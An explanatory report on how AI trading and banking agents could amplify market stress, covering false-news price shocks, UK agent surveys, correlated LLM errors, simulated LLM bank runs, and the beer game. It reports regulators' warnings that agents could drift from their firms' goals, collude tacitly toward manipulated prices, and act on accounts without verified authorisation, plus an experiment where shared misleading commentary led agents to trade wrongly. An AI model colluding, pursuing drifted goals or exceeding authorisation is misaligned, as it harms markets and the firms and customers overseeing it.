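Reports in 2013 put the fall in the value of the S&P 500 at $136.5 billion, which International Business Times explains as a 0.93 per cent drop in an index worth about $14.6 trillion. Investors who held their shares through the five-minute fall and recovery lost none of it. Those who sold near the bottom lost money to the people who bought from them. A fund that sold $10 million of shares at the low and bought them back after the recovery would have lost about $94,000.

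An investor with a stop order can lose money this way without deciding to sell. If a dip triggers the order and the price rebounds a minute later, the investor has already sold at the lower price and misses the recovery.

Baldauf and Mollner studied a less visible group, the slower market makers. When bad news arrives, fast firms cancel their outdated orders in time, while slow firms buy from sellers who have seen the news. The fast firms then reach the front of the queue at the new price. Baldauf and Mollner estimated the speed of 90 trading organisations in Toronto from their behaviour on the morning of the tweet. After the tweet, the faster organisations improved their profit from standing orders by 79 Canadian cents a second relative to the slower ones, or about C$110 each over the 140 seconds studied.

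The sum is tiny, and it values every trade at the 1:10 p.m. price, set before traders knew of the hoax. A slow firm that bought too early and held the shares for three more minutes would have recovered most of its loss. Hunsader's description of such episodes as "a lot of paper cuts" seems about right for 2013.

The losses in 2025 could be larger. Someone who put $10,000 into an S&P 500 fund at the peak of the rumour and sold at the close would have lost about $350. The owner of the small X account said publicly that they had traded on the swing, though NBC News could not establish whether the headline had started with that account.

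### How long false prices last

Research on false and outdated news suggests that quick recoveries are common but not guaranteed. *Representing Big Data as Networks* (2017) studied tweets that repeated old news about companies. The tweets moved prices, but the effect appeared and reversed in less than a day, compared with two weeks in earlier research on a different source of price pressure. In *Fake News*, Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner examined paid stock-promotion articles that the SEC had prosecuted as fake. The articles temporarily moved the share prices of small firms but not large ones, perhaps because more people check articles about large firms.

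False news can depress a single company's share price for longer than it depresses the whole market. On 8 September 2008, investors mistook an old article about United Airlines' 2002 bankruptcy for news of a new one. The share price fell by as much as 76 per cent within minutes, before the Nasdaq exchange halted trading. According to Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, the shares closed 11.2 per cent down even though the error was public by then, and took a week to regain their earlier price. In 2018, a false report about the property company Farmland Partners cut its share price by more than 40 per cent in a day, according to University of Colorado Boulder (2025).

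False posts on market-moving subjects still circulate. In October 2026, people shared a screenshot of a message in which Trump appeared to scold Ukraine's president over attacks on refineries. Lead Stories' *Trump Did NOT Post A Truth Social Message* (2026) showed that the screenshot was fake but did not mention any effect on prices. Once US shares trade through the night, a similar post could appear at three in the morning, when trading is thinner and the people able to deny it may be asleep.

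## AI agents as traders: experiments and actual use

AI agents built on LLMs matter to markets because they can take over decisions that used to need a person's judgement. They are slow by the standards of modern markets. An agent usually needs at least a second to read some text and decide what to do, while firms on the London Stock Exchange win and lose races to trade by millionths of a second.

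In the Flash Crash, software sold the fund company's 75,000 futures contracts, but people had followed the news from Europe, decided to hedge, settled the size of the sale and chosen the 9 per cent setting. This took time, and each decision gave a colleague the chance to object. An AI agent could do all of this work and then start the selling program, so it could speed up the decision as well as the trading that older software had already made faster.

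### What firms let agents do

The best evidence on actual use is *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey the Bank of England conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 of them answered detailed questions about agents.

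| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms | Approximate number out of 105 |
|---|---|---|
| Support decisions | 80% | 84 |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% | 48 |
| Act on their own, but need human approval for certain actions | 22% | 23 |
| Start and carry out actions with limited human involvement at the time | 2% | 2 |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because many firms use several kinds of agent. Most of these agents have nothing to do with trading, and the most common kinds help with office work and coding. No more than 9 per cent of firms used agents, or planned to in the coming year, for sensitive work such as executing trades or starting payments. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide on trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report.

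The survey counts firms rather than the money they trade. Knight Capital alone handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, so one large firm could put more orders under an agent's control than dozens of small ones. The firms also described their own practices, and only around half said they continuously monitor their AI systems or review them periodically.

A firm that never lets AI trade can still depend on it. Outside suppliers provided 53 per cent of the AI systems that firms classed as highly material, up from 35 per cent in 2024. 凤凰网 reports that only 24 per cent of firms said they understood suppliers' systems in depth, and 81 per cent relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances. A faulty update from one supplier could make several firms miscalculate their risks at once. Their engineers would then all be waiting for that supplier to find the fault, so their response times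 would be correlated too.

### Warnings from the Bank of England

In her June 2026 speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, agreed that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but warned that this could change quickly (Breeden, 2026). Her main worry was that agents might all respond to the same trigger in the same way and so amplify price swings when a market is already under stress. This would be worse if the agents' goals had drifted from the ones their firms gave them.

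Breeden thought it "unlikely to be realistic" to rely on a human in the loop for everything an agent does. Requiring approval for each action would slow the agent down and do little about correlated behaviour. Twenty people at twenty firms could each approve a sensible-looking sale without knowing that the other nineteen were doing the same.

Breeden did say that a human must be accountable for the models, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤*, a Hong Kong news report on the speech. The FCA's chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, took a similar position in Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). She said that existing rules would hold bosses responsible for wrongdoing, and named the pace at which agents act as the main source of new risk. The threat of punishment may make managers more careful when they set an agent's limits, but it cannot stop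 a fault that is already running.

The speech also raised the possibility of new safeguards, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. Existing trading halts stop everyone, including AI agents. A switch for AI agents alone would be new, but exchanges would have to know which orders came from agents. It could also backfire if agents were doing much of the buying, because switching them off would remove buyers from a falling market, as the separate pauses at individual firms did in 2010.

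Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has become more worried about AI. He discussed how it might harm financial stability in a 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?*. In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). On 12 November 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported his warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers.

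Collusion in this sense does not require an agreement. 凤凰网 describes a Wharton School simulation in which AI programs never communicated but gradually arrived at manipulated prices by responding to one another's moves.

Later that month the Financial Policy Committee judged that AI agents still had limited use in systemically important financial functions, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The committee added that agents could strain markets even if each one worked as intended, a problem Galaz and Pierre call hyperfunctionality. Officials and trading firms therefore disagree less than the headlines suggest, since neither group thinks that agents run markets today. How quickly firms will change their minds matters, because they can give an agent new permissions in an afternoon, while new rules take years. Parliament's Treasury Committee has accused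 the Bank of a "wait and see" approach, but Breeden's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) rejects that description.

### Errors that do not average out

One might hope that a market with many AI traders would be safe because their mistakes cancel out, with one buying too much while another buys too little. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, set out when this hope fails. They divide the action a of agent i into two parts:

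aᵢ(t) = λᵢ · G(t − 1) + rᵢ(t)

Here G is the gap between an asset's true value and its current price. If a share worth $120 trades at $100, G is 20, and λ measures how strongly the agent buys in response. This buying is the corrective part, since it pushes the price toward the true value. The non-corrective part, r, is everything else, such as the agent's reaction to a recent trend, a shortage of cash or a news story. Trading for these reasons isn't necessarily a mistake, but it can move the price away from the true value.

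Suppose there are N agents, that the non-corrective part has the same variance σ² for each of them, and that the average correlation between two agents' non-corrective parts is ρ. The variance of their average is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by N². There are N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ², so

Var = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as the number of agents grows, but the second does not, because the number of pairs of agents grows about as fast as the N² in the denominator. Adding enough agents therefore removes almost all of the error when ρ = 0 but none of it when ρ = 1.

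The formula is ordinary statistics and applies equally to people, but the size of ρ for LLMs was unknown. To measure it, Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 market scenarios that varied the gap between price and value, the recent trend, the volatility and analysts' views. They averaged each model's five answers to each scenario, subtracted the part that the gap explained, and compared what remained for all 21 pairs of models.

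They put the floor, ρσ², at 0.010, against a variance of 0.021 for a single model. This implies that ρ is about 0.48. The formula then gives these variances for groups of different sizes:

| Models in the group | Variance with the measured correlation | Variance if the models were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0210 | 0.0210 |
| 2 | 0.0155 | 0.0105 |
| 8 | 0.0114 | 0.0026 |
| 100 | 0.0101 | 0.0002 |

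However large the group, its errors average out only about as well as those of two independent models.

Pairs of more capable models were also more strongly correlated, whether the researchers measured capability by MMLU-Pro, an exam in many subjects, or by Chatbot Arena scores, which are based on people's votes for the better of two answers. Whether the two models came from the same company made no statistically significant difference. Ross and colleagues conclude that buying models from more suppliers would not deal with the main cause of correlated failures.

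That conclusion is less well supported than the formula. The paper's appendix lists eight models, two each from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Any seven of these include only three pairs from the same company, which is too few to show that a shared supplier doesn't matter. The 21 pairs also overlap, since each model appears in six of them, so they provide less evidence than 21 independent observations would.

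A higher correlation doesn't necessarily raise the floor. If better models doubled ρ but halved σ², the floor would stay the same. Ross and colleagues recognise that capability could affect both, but they report one floor for the whole group, not separate floors for weaker and stronger models. Averaging five answers also removed some of each model's random variation. Single answers would vary more, so the floor would be the same size but would make up less than the measured half of one model's variance.

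### When every agent reads the same commentary

Ross and colleagues then put LLM traders into a simulated market for one asset, which runs for 100 rounds. The asset's true value starts at 100, jumps to 120 in round 33 and drops to 90 in round 66. In each round the agents see the price, its recent history, their own cash and holdings, and an imprecise signal of the true value, then decide whether to buy, sell or hold, and how much to trade. The price rises when purchases exceed sales and falls when sales exceed purchases. The other participants are a market maker and "noise traders", who buy and sell at random.

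For each of the three models tested, the market price stayed closer to the true value as LLMs replaced more of the noise traders. The least cautious model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, did best. When all the traders were copies of it, λ was about 1.51 and the price was off by 1.33 on average. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, a more capable model that traded less aggressively, λ was about 1.15 and the average error was 2.10. Strong corrections worked well here because the agents saw up-to-date prices. The equation for delayed corrections suggests that if their information were several rounds old, the most aggressive traders would be the first to overshoot.

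In a further experiment, every agent also read eight pieces of market commentary each round. In one version the commentary was generic and mixed, and the LLMs still followed the true value better than noise traders did. In the other, all eight pieces claimed that the signal overstated the asset's value by 25 to 30 per cent and told the agents to trade on a lower estimate.

Suppose the true value has just risen to 120 while the price is still 100. An agent that trusts the commentary will divide 120 by 1.25 or 1.3 and value the asset at 92 to 96. It will then sell when it should buy, and so will every other agent, having all read the same commentary. Existing trading halts would not catch this error, because they respond to price moves and the price wrongly stays at 100.

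When only LLMs traded, the average error rose to between five and seven times that of a market with only noise traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction 42 per cent of the time, Claude Haiku 4.5 54 per cent and Gemini 68 per cent. With the mixed commentary, every order from all three models had pushed the price in the right direction.

Noise traders are an odd comparison, though, because they ignore all news, so false news can't mislead them. Human traders might well have believed the same false claim if they had heard it from eight analysts and no one had contradicted it. The experiment shows that shared misinformation can turn helpful AI traders into harmful ones, but it doesn't show that AI traders are easier to fool than people.

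The simulation also leaves out corrections. Its false commentary continues to the end, whereas the White House denied the tariff rumour of April 2025 within half an hour. An agent that can read a false report can also read a denial, and might act on it faster than a person would, but Ross and colleagues did not test this.

The researchers also ran few trials, repeating each version of the first market experiment five times and each version of the commentary experiment three times. They varied the share of LLM traders in the market but did not test how the errors changed with the total number of agents, which is the relationship the formula describes. Some of the agents' similarity came from the set-up, since they began with the same cash and holdings and tended to hit their limits at about the same time.

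### An experiment in which AI herded less than people

Hansen and Lee (2025) reached a more reassuring result in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve working paper. They repeated a 2009 experiment by Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino in which 32 finance professionals in London had traded an imaginary asset, but used LLMs as the traders.

The asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Each of eight traders gets a private signal, white or blue, that is right 70 per cent of the time. They trade one after another, and everyone sees the earlier trades. The price starts at 50 and changes after each trade to reflect what that trade suggests about the asset's value.

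Herding here means following the majority of earlier traders regardless of one's own signal. In the simplest version of the game, this is always a mistake. After the first trader buys, the price rises to 70, which already reflects that trader's good signal. If the second trader has a bad signal, the two signals cancel out and the asset is worth 50 on average, so the second trader should sell at 70.

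In this version, AI agents followed their own signals, whichever colour they saw, in 61 per cent of decisions, compared with 46 per cent for the professionals. In another version the AI figure reached 97 per cent, while the professionals' figure never exceeded 51 per cent. AI agents made the same trade whatever their signal in at most 9 per cent of decisions, against about 20 per cent for people. When the AI agents did this, they usually traded against the crowd.

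But traders sometimes do better by copying others than by following their own signals. In a second version, the market maker who sets the price doesn't know whether there has been any news, and so raises the price more cautiously after each purchase. By Hansen and Lee's formulas, the price is only about 58 after two purchases in a row. A trader who knows there has been news should still value the asset at about 69, even with a bad signal, and copy the earlier buyers. The AI agents often missed this because they relied too much on their own signals. When Hansen and Lee told them in which cases copying would be profitable, they copied more, but still reluctantly. Trading firms would probably give their agents similar guidance to increase profits, so agents in real markets may herd more than those in the basic experiment.

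When the researchers changed the colours so that green stood for a good signal and red for a bad one, the agents behaved much as before. When they swapped the two colours, very few of the agents' decisions were rational, even though the instructions explained what each colour meant. The models had evidently learned the usual meanings of the colours from human writing. Many models learn from similar text, so they could share such associations and make the same mistakes at the same time.

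The two studies are compatible because they test different kinds of similarity. In the Federal Reserve experiment, each agent has its own signal and must decide whether to ignore it and copy others. In the market with misleading commentary, agents can act alike without copying each other because they have all read the same commentary. Hansen and Lee mention this second case under the name "spurious herding", and deliberately leave aside the danger of many firms relying on the same models.

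If nine agents always follow their own signals, each right 70 per cent of the time, and the signals are independent, the majority is right about 90 per cent of the time. If all nine receive the same signal, they are all wrong 30 per cent of the time. Agents that never copy one another are therefore a safeguard only if they have different information, and in real markets they may read many of the same headlines.

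Hansen and Lee used four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3, which are now old. Ross and colleagues used newer models, but most are small and cheap, and none is among the strongest today. If correlation does grow with capability, current models may behave more alike than the ones in either study. But they may also be better at recognising false reports, so fewer of them might act on one.

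### Project Logos and the missing clock

None of these experiments measured speed. The agents traded in turns or rounds, and a round could stand for a second or a week. The studies therefore provide evidence about correlated behaviour, but not about whether people would have time to step in. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that AI will probably make financial crises more intense because it can respond quickly to shocks. Hansen and Lee cite this argument, but their experiment does not test it.

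Speed and correlation make each other worse. Suppose the same bad news persuades twenty funds to sell $200 million of shares each. If their committees decide at different times over four hours, and each fund sells as soon as it decides, the market has to absorb an average of about $17 million a minute. If AI agents at all twenty funds decide within five minutes, the average rises to $800 million a minute. Each fund makes the same decision in both cases, and the agents can cause this difference even if they are much slower than high-frequency traders. A fund can reduce the danger by capping how much its agent may sell per minute, but it has little reason to sell slowly if it expects the other nineteen to sell fast.

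BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a joint project of the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. The project will place portfolio managers based on LLMs and others that follow fixed rules in the same kind of simulated market, then compare how they divide their money among investments. The banks want to learn how the LLM-based managers interpret information and respond to constraints over time, and which conditions make their decisions more or less alike.

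Breeden hopes this work can also help identify safeguards, such as market-wide kill switches or public-policy goals built into the agents' own objectives. The project's description does not mention how long the agents take to decide, so the project may not address speed either. It does not seem to have published results yet. The BIS listed it as ongoing in June 2026, and Business Quarter still described it as under way on 27 November.

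## Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023, and simulated runs by AI depositors

A bank has to pay its depositors whenever they ask, whereas a seller of shares has to find a buyer first. If enough depositors ask at once, the bank can fail within days. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology companies and their investors, failed in March 2023, less than two days after an announcement that alarmed its customers. People, not AI, decided to withdraw their money. AI agents might one day make such decisions faster, and researchers have begun to simulate banks whose depositors are all LLMs.

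### Why a solvent bank can fail

Banks take deposits that customers can withdraw at any time and put most of the money into loans and bonds that pay out years later. Ruaño and Rajan's *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026) notes that the standard explanation of runs is a model by the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig, which starts from this mismatch.

*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) illustrates the problem with an imaginary bank in which 15 depositors have each put 1 unit. The bank holds 1.125 in cash and 15.075 in long-term assets. Each unit of assets pays 1.131 at maturity but only 0.85 if the bank sells it early. A depositor who stays to the end should receive 1.114, and one who withdraws early gets 1 back.

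If everyone stays, the bank ends up with about 18.2 and owes 16.7, so it is solvent. If w depositors leave, it pays them first from its cash and then by selling assets at the low price. It can still pay the others in full as long as

1.131 × [15.075 − (w − 1.125)/0.85] ≥ 1.114 × (15 − w)

This holds until w reaches about 8.5, so the bank can survive eight withdrawals but not nine. After the ninth it fails, sells what is left, and pays the remaining six depositors about 0.82 each. On these figures, staying pays better on average only if the bank has at least a 61 per cent chance of surviving. A depositor who knows the assets are sound may therefore still withdraw because the others might.

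### Forty billion dollars in a day

SVB had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds while interest rates were low, and the bonds lost value when rates rose in 2022. By the end of that year its unrealised losses were nearly as large as its capital. SVB was therefore less clearly solvent than the imaginary bank, and its depositors had reason to worry.

The Federal Reserve (2023), SVB's main federal supervisor, published a review of the failure seven weeks after it happened.

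| Date in March 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| Wednesday 8, after markets close | SVB announces a $1.8 billion loss on a sale of bonds and a plan to raise new capital |
| Thursday 9 | Customers withdraw more than $40 billion |
| Friday 10, morning | SVB expects customers to withdraw another $100 billion that day, and California's banking regulator closes it |
| Sunday 12, evening | The US government guarantees all of SVB's deposits |

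Depositors withdrew about a quarter of SVB's deposits on Thursday, and the withdrawals expected on Friday would have brought the total to about 85 per cent. Earlier large runs were much slower.

| Bank | Share of deposits withdrawn | Period | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continental Illinois, 1984 | 30% | 10 days | 3% |
| Washington Mutual, 2008 | 10% | 16 days | 0.6% |
| Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | 25% | 1 day | 25% |

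Many people blamed the run on social media and online banking, and Bloomberg's *Banks Must Prepare for a High-Speed Run on Deposits* (2026) includes both in its explanation. Customers could read about the bank's loss and one another's withdrawals on Twitter and in group chats, then move their money without visiting a branch.

SVB's mix of depositors also helps explain the run. US deposit insurance covers $250,000 per customer at each bank, and about 94 per cent of the money deposited at SVB was uninsured. The ten largest accounts together held $13.3 billion, so ten decisions could have produced about a third of Thursday's withdrawals. Many customers were start-ups with the same investors, and some of those investors advised them to withdraw their money.

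A crude comparison of the three banks in the table suggests that technology sped up SVB's run, but that the run was likely to happen mainly because of who held the deposits. Continental Illinois, which also depended on large uninsured depositors, lost deposits about five times as fast as Washington Mutual, even though its run came long before smartphones and Washington Mutual's customers already had online banking. SVB lost deposits about eight times as fast as Continental Illinois. Technology probably accounts for some of that difference, but the close connections among SVB's customers may too. Most other banks' customers had the same phones and could read the same tweets, but they did not withdraw a quarter of their deposits that day.

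SVB's weaknesses had developed much more slowly than the run. Supervisors had noticed many of them and had plenty of time to act before 8 March, but almost none afterwards. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had also spent more than seven months preparing an informal enforcement agreement, which they never delivered.

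The Federal Reserve blamed SVB's managers first, but found that its own supervisors had underestimated the bank's weaknesses as it grew and had done too little about those they found. It also blamed looser rules adopted in 2019 and a less assertive style of supervision. Michael Barr, who led the review, had reason to stress that last point because he had succeeded the official who oversaw the 2019 changes, as KQED reported.

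### Fifteen AI depositors

Fu and colleagues ran their simulation, FRAIL, with seven LLMs accessed in September 2026. In the bank-run game, 15 copies of one model act as depositors at the imaginary bank for up to 12 rounds. In each round, every depositor sees the bank's accounts from the end of the previous round and states a probability of withdrawing. A random draw then decides whether it withdraws. The bank can pay out at most 3.75 units a round. The depositors cannot communicate, and nobody tells them to harm the bank.

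In a second game, a borrower owes money to eight lenders, whose loans fall due in four batches. A lender whose loan is due can demand repayment or extend the loan for a round. The borrower's first assets do not mature until round four, and selling them early brings in only 70 per cent of their face value.

Each model played each game five times, for a total of 35 episodes per game. The bank failed in 27 of its 35 episodes (77 per cent), and the borrower defaulted in 29 of its 35 (83 per cent). All but three of the defaults came before any of the borrower's assets had matured. No model was reliable in both games. With DeepSeek's model, the bank survived all five episodes but the borrower defaulted in all five. With Claude Sonnet 5, the bank failed every time and the borrower avoided default three times.

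Fu and colleagues then let the agents promise to stay, and the software enforced those promises. In one version the bank or borrower paid for the promises, and in another it asked for them without paying. In a third, the depositors or lenders formed their own coalition, whose members could see how much money the others had committed and had to give notice before leaving.

| Arrangement | Bank failures out of 35 | Borrower defaults out of 35 |
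|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 29 |
| Paid promises | 16 | 17 |
| Unpaid promises to the bank or borrower | 10 | 13 |
| Coalitions | 9 | 15 |

Coalitions reduced bank failures to 26 per cent, although unpaid promises to the bank worked almost as well. Paid promises helped less because the payments counted as debts and weakened the bank, so it offered few of them.

The imaginary bank can survive eight withdrawals, so if seven of its 15 depositors cannot leave, the others have nothing to fear from a run. In the coalition version, agents committed an average of 6.35 units in the first round, which is almost enough. Agents outside the coalition kept reporting a withdrawal probability of about 20 per cent, whereas without any arrangement the figure rose towards 53 per cent. Promises made later help less, because by then the bank has sold assets at a loss to pay the depositors who left.

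Episodes also succeeded more often when agents committed money early. The success rate was 82 per cent when agents had committed more than 45 per cent of the money within three rounds, and 37 per cent when they had committed a tenth or less. Some of this gap may reflect differences between models, since a model inclined to cooperate would both promise early and leave its money in the bank. The arrangements also gave agents more recent information than the basic game did, and the experiment does not separate the effect of the information from that of the promises.

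The average for coalitions combines very different results from different models. All nine bank failures came from the two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, while the other five models saved the bank every time. A real bank could not count on coalitions if their success depended on which model its customers used.

### How far to trust the simulation

Five episodes per condition are too few to conclude much about any single model. If a model's bank had a 30 per cent chance of surviving each episode, it would still fail in all five about one time in six. The evidence is stronger for the pattern across seven models, particularly the large drop in failures once agents could make promises.

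Using the same model for every depositor also makes them behave more alike than real customers would. A mix of models might do better, since seven depositors who never withdrew would save the bank whatever the others did. But agents that keep their deposits in the bank when grouped with copies of themselves might withdraw when they see other models withdrawing. Fu and colleagues did not test mixed groups.

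The 77 per cent failure rate is not a forecast for real banks, because the researchers deliberately chose figures that made failure likely if the depositors did not coordinate. The game also has no deposit insurance or central bank, and its instructions include a reminder that heavy withdrawals may signal danger. The thin margin does not fully explain the result, however. In an easier version with more cash and higher returns, the bank could survive 11 withdrawals by the same calculation, but it still failed in 17 of 20 episodes with the four models tested.

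The random draws are a less obvious problem. Even an agent that states only a 7 per cent chance of withdrawing in each of 12 rounds has a 58 per cent chance of leaving at some point. Fifteen such agents would make nearly nine withdrawals on average, enough to break the bank. The agents don't know how many rounds there are, so they can't allow for this. This effect cannot explain all the failures, because the stated probabilities rose far above 7 per cent, but there might be fewer failures if agents simply chose to stay or leave. The experiment also had no human players for comparison, so it cannot show whether AI depositors panic more readily than people.

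### How soon agents could move deposits

FRAIL's rounds have no fixed length, so it provides no evidence about speed. The run on SVB showed how fast people can empty a bank, and central bankers worry that AI agents could do it faster. According to Business Quarter, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in November 2026 that widespread use of autonomous systems could make deposits move faster and leave less time to respond. The committee's own summary, in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), is more general. It cites recent incidents that showed how hard it is to control "both individual agents and multi-agent dynamics", and treats AI agents mainly as a source of cyber and operational risk.

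Barr, still a Federal Reserve governor, gave a similar warning on 16 November, saying that agents might detect better interest rates or signs of strain and move deposits automatically, as EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reported. The IMF's *Containing Technology-Driven Bank Runs* (2024) had already described tools that would instantly spread a customer's money across banks based on interest rates, perceived safety or diversification, and suggested that identity checks might not stop such tools from opening new accounts.

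AI agents could also remove pauses that helped in 2023. Most of SVB's customers slept between Thursday's withdrawals and Friday's, and the weekend gave the government two days to arrange its guarantee. Agents can act at any hour, and instant-payment systems run all night.

For now, the largest US banks do not let outside AI agents move customers' money. JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and the broker Charles Schwab all said so in one week of October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026), though they still allow authorised connections to read balances. Hong (2026), in *‘You don’t want rogue agents'*, reported that JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, cited security. Schwab was blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, dozens of times a week, very few for a firm with tens of millions of accounts. Barr said that banks had found agents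 trying to act in retail accounts and had no way to verify that the customer had authorised them.

Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, gives technical hurdles and depositors' inertia as reasons not to expect such a run soon. Inertia may be the weaker reason, because the main appeal of an agent is that it does what its owner never gets round to doing. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits* (2026), customers of JPMorgan, Wells Fargo and Bank of America alone keep about $1.6 trillion in accounts that earn them nothing, largely because they rarely shop around. The technical hurdles are partly bank policies, which banks could change quickly. Bank of America is already working out liability rules with agent developers.

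An agent-driven run on a large bank therefore looks unlikely in the next few months, though the tools that could make one possible are developing quickly. Agents that manage cash for companies may deserve more attention than consumer agents, because they could do more damage with far fewer users. Most households' deposits are below the $250,000 insurance limit, whereas the money that left SVB belonged mainly to companies with far more than that in their accounts.

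### Deposit insurance and other brakes

Deposit insurance has the same effect as depositors promising to stay, without requiring them to promise. In the imaginary bank, a fully insured depositor would get at least 1 back even if the bank failed, and so would gain nothing by leaving early. Because the guarantee is already in place, it requires no quick decision during a run, and an AI agent could take it into account as easily as a person could.

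Deposit insurance removes the fear of losing money, but agents could still drain an insured bank by moving deposits to banks that pay more interest. However, an agent might also split a company's money among several banks to keep each deposit under the insurance limit. If many did this, banks would hold less uninsured money and runs would become less likely. Raising the limit would have a similar effect, but a bank whose depositors are fully insured can take bigger risks without scaring them away.

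Banks can also limit how much customers withdraw in a day, which gives managers and regulators time to respond. FRAIL had such a limit, but it only delayed the failures. Depositors who expect a limit may also rush to withdraw before it takes effect, as traders may rush to sell before a trading halt.

A central bank can lend a solvent bank the cash to pay depositors, so that the bank does not have to sell assets at a loss. The loan needs collateral, and SVB had too little ready at the Federal Reserve when the run began. The faster a run could be, the more collateral a bank needs to arrange in advance.

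Rules for agents are at an earlier stage. Britain's FCA plans a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). A bank that could identify withdrawals made by agents could slow them down while still serving customers who came in person. One proposal, made in a Banking Dive interview, is for the industry to spend six months to a year building a first version of a system that would give regulators live information during a banking crisis. Live data would help regulators see a run sooner, but SVB's supervisors already knew about many of its problems and had not made the bank fix them.

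## Automated ordering and pricing in supply chains

Goods move no faster than lorries and ships, whereas depositors can empty a bank in two days because money moves electronically. Software can forecast sales, place an order or change a price within seconds, but the shop still waits days or weeks for the delivery. This delay gives people time to notice a bad order. It also causes problems, because whoever places the orders has to act long before seeing the result.

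### The beer game

Executives at Procter & Gamble noticed that families bought Pampers nappies at a fairly steady rate, but retailers' orders to wholesalers varied considerably, and wholesalers' orders to the company varied even more. They called this the bullwhip effect, as Chen, Drezner and colleagues recount in *The Bullwhip Effect*.

The beer game, which MIT developed for management students, reproduces the effect with four players: a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player ships beer to the stage below and decides how many cases to order from the stage above. An order takes three or four weeks to arrive, or longer if the supplier has run out. Players pay $0.50 a week for each case in stock and $1 for each case they owe but cannot deliver. They may not talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Customers buy four cases a week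 until week five, and eight every week from then on.

In *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, Sterman (1987) analysed 11 games with reliable records, played by 44 people ranging from undergraduates to senior executives. On average, factory orders peaked at 32 cases a week, about 15 weeks after customer demand had risen from four cases a week to eight. The variance of factory orders was 5.5 times that of retailers' orders, and teams' costs were ten times what they would have been under a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings. Afterwards, most players blamed the customers. When Sterman asked them to sketch customer demand, they typically drew a steep rise followed by a collapse, and some refused to believe the real figures.

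Sterman found that a short formula explained about 70 per cent of the variation in the players' orders:

Order = F + α(T − I − βG), and never less than zero

F is the player's forecast of incoming orders, T is the target for stock, I is the stock in hand minus any unfilled orders, and G is the goods ordered but not yet delivered. Each week the player corrects a share α of the shortfall, but counts only a share β of the goods on order. The average β was 0.34, so players on average ignored about two-thirds of the beer already on its way.

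Suppose a player is 12 cases short, corrects 65 per cent of the perceived shortfall each week and waits three weeks for delivery. If the player ignores goods already on order (β = 0), the shortfall looks the same each week, so the player orders 7.8 extra cases three times. The total is 23 cases, nearly twice what the player needs. If the player fully counts the goods on order (β = 1), the extra orders are 7.8, 2.7 and 1.0 cases, or 11.5 in total. One actual participant, playing the factory, corrected 65 per cent of the shortfall and ignored the goods on order. This player's orders reached 50 cases a week, and the stock later rose to 69 cases. Sterman compares such players to a diner who, still hungry, orders another dinner each time the waiter passes.

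Costs in Sterman's simulations were lowest when α = 1 and β = 1, meaning that each week's order corrected the whole shortfall and counted everything already on order. Strong, frequent corrections are therefore safe for someone who keeps track of corrections that have not yet taken effect. The equation for delayed corrections does not cover this case.

Sterman suspected that whole industries make the same error because each firm sees a shortage but not what its competitors have already ordered or started to build. He did not think that real managers forget their own orders. Uncertainty about customer demand does not fully explain the swings in orders either. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, told every player how likely each level of demand was, and the swings still grew from stage to stage.

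### How forecasting adds to the swings

Ordering software can produce a bullwhip effect, in which orders vary more than sales, even if it keeps track of every order already placed. A retailer who restores the total of stock and goods on order to the same target every week reorders what customers bought, so orders vary exactly as much as sales. The bullwhip effect starts when the target changes. Firms commonly base the target on a forecast, which changes with each new week of sales.

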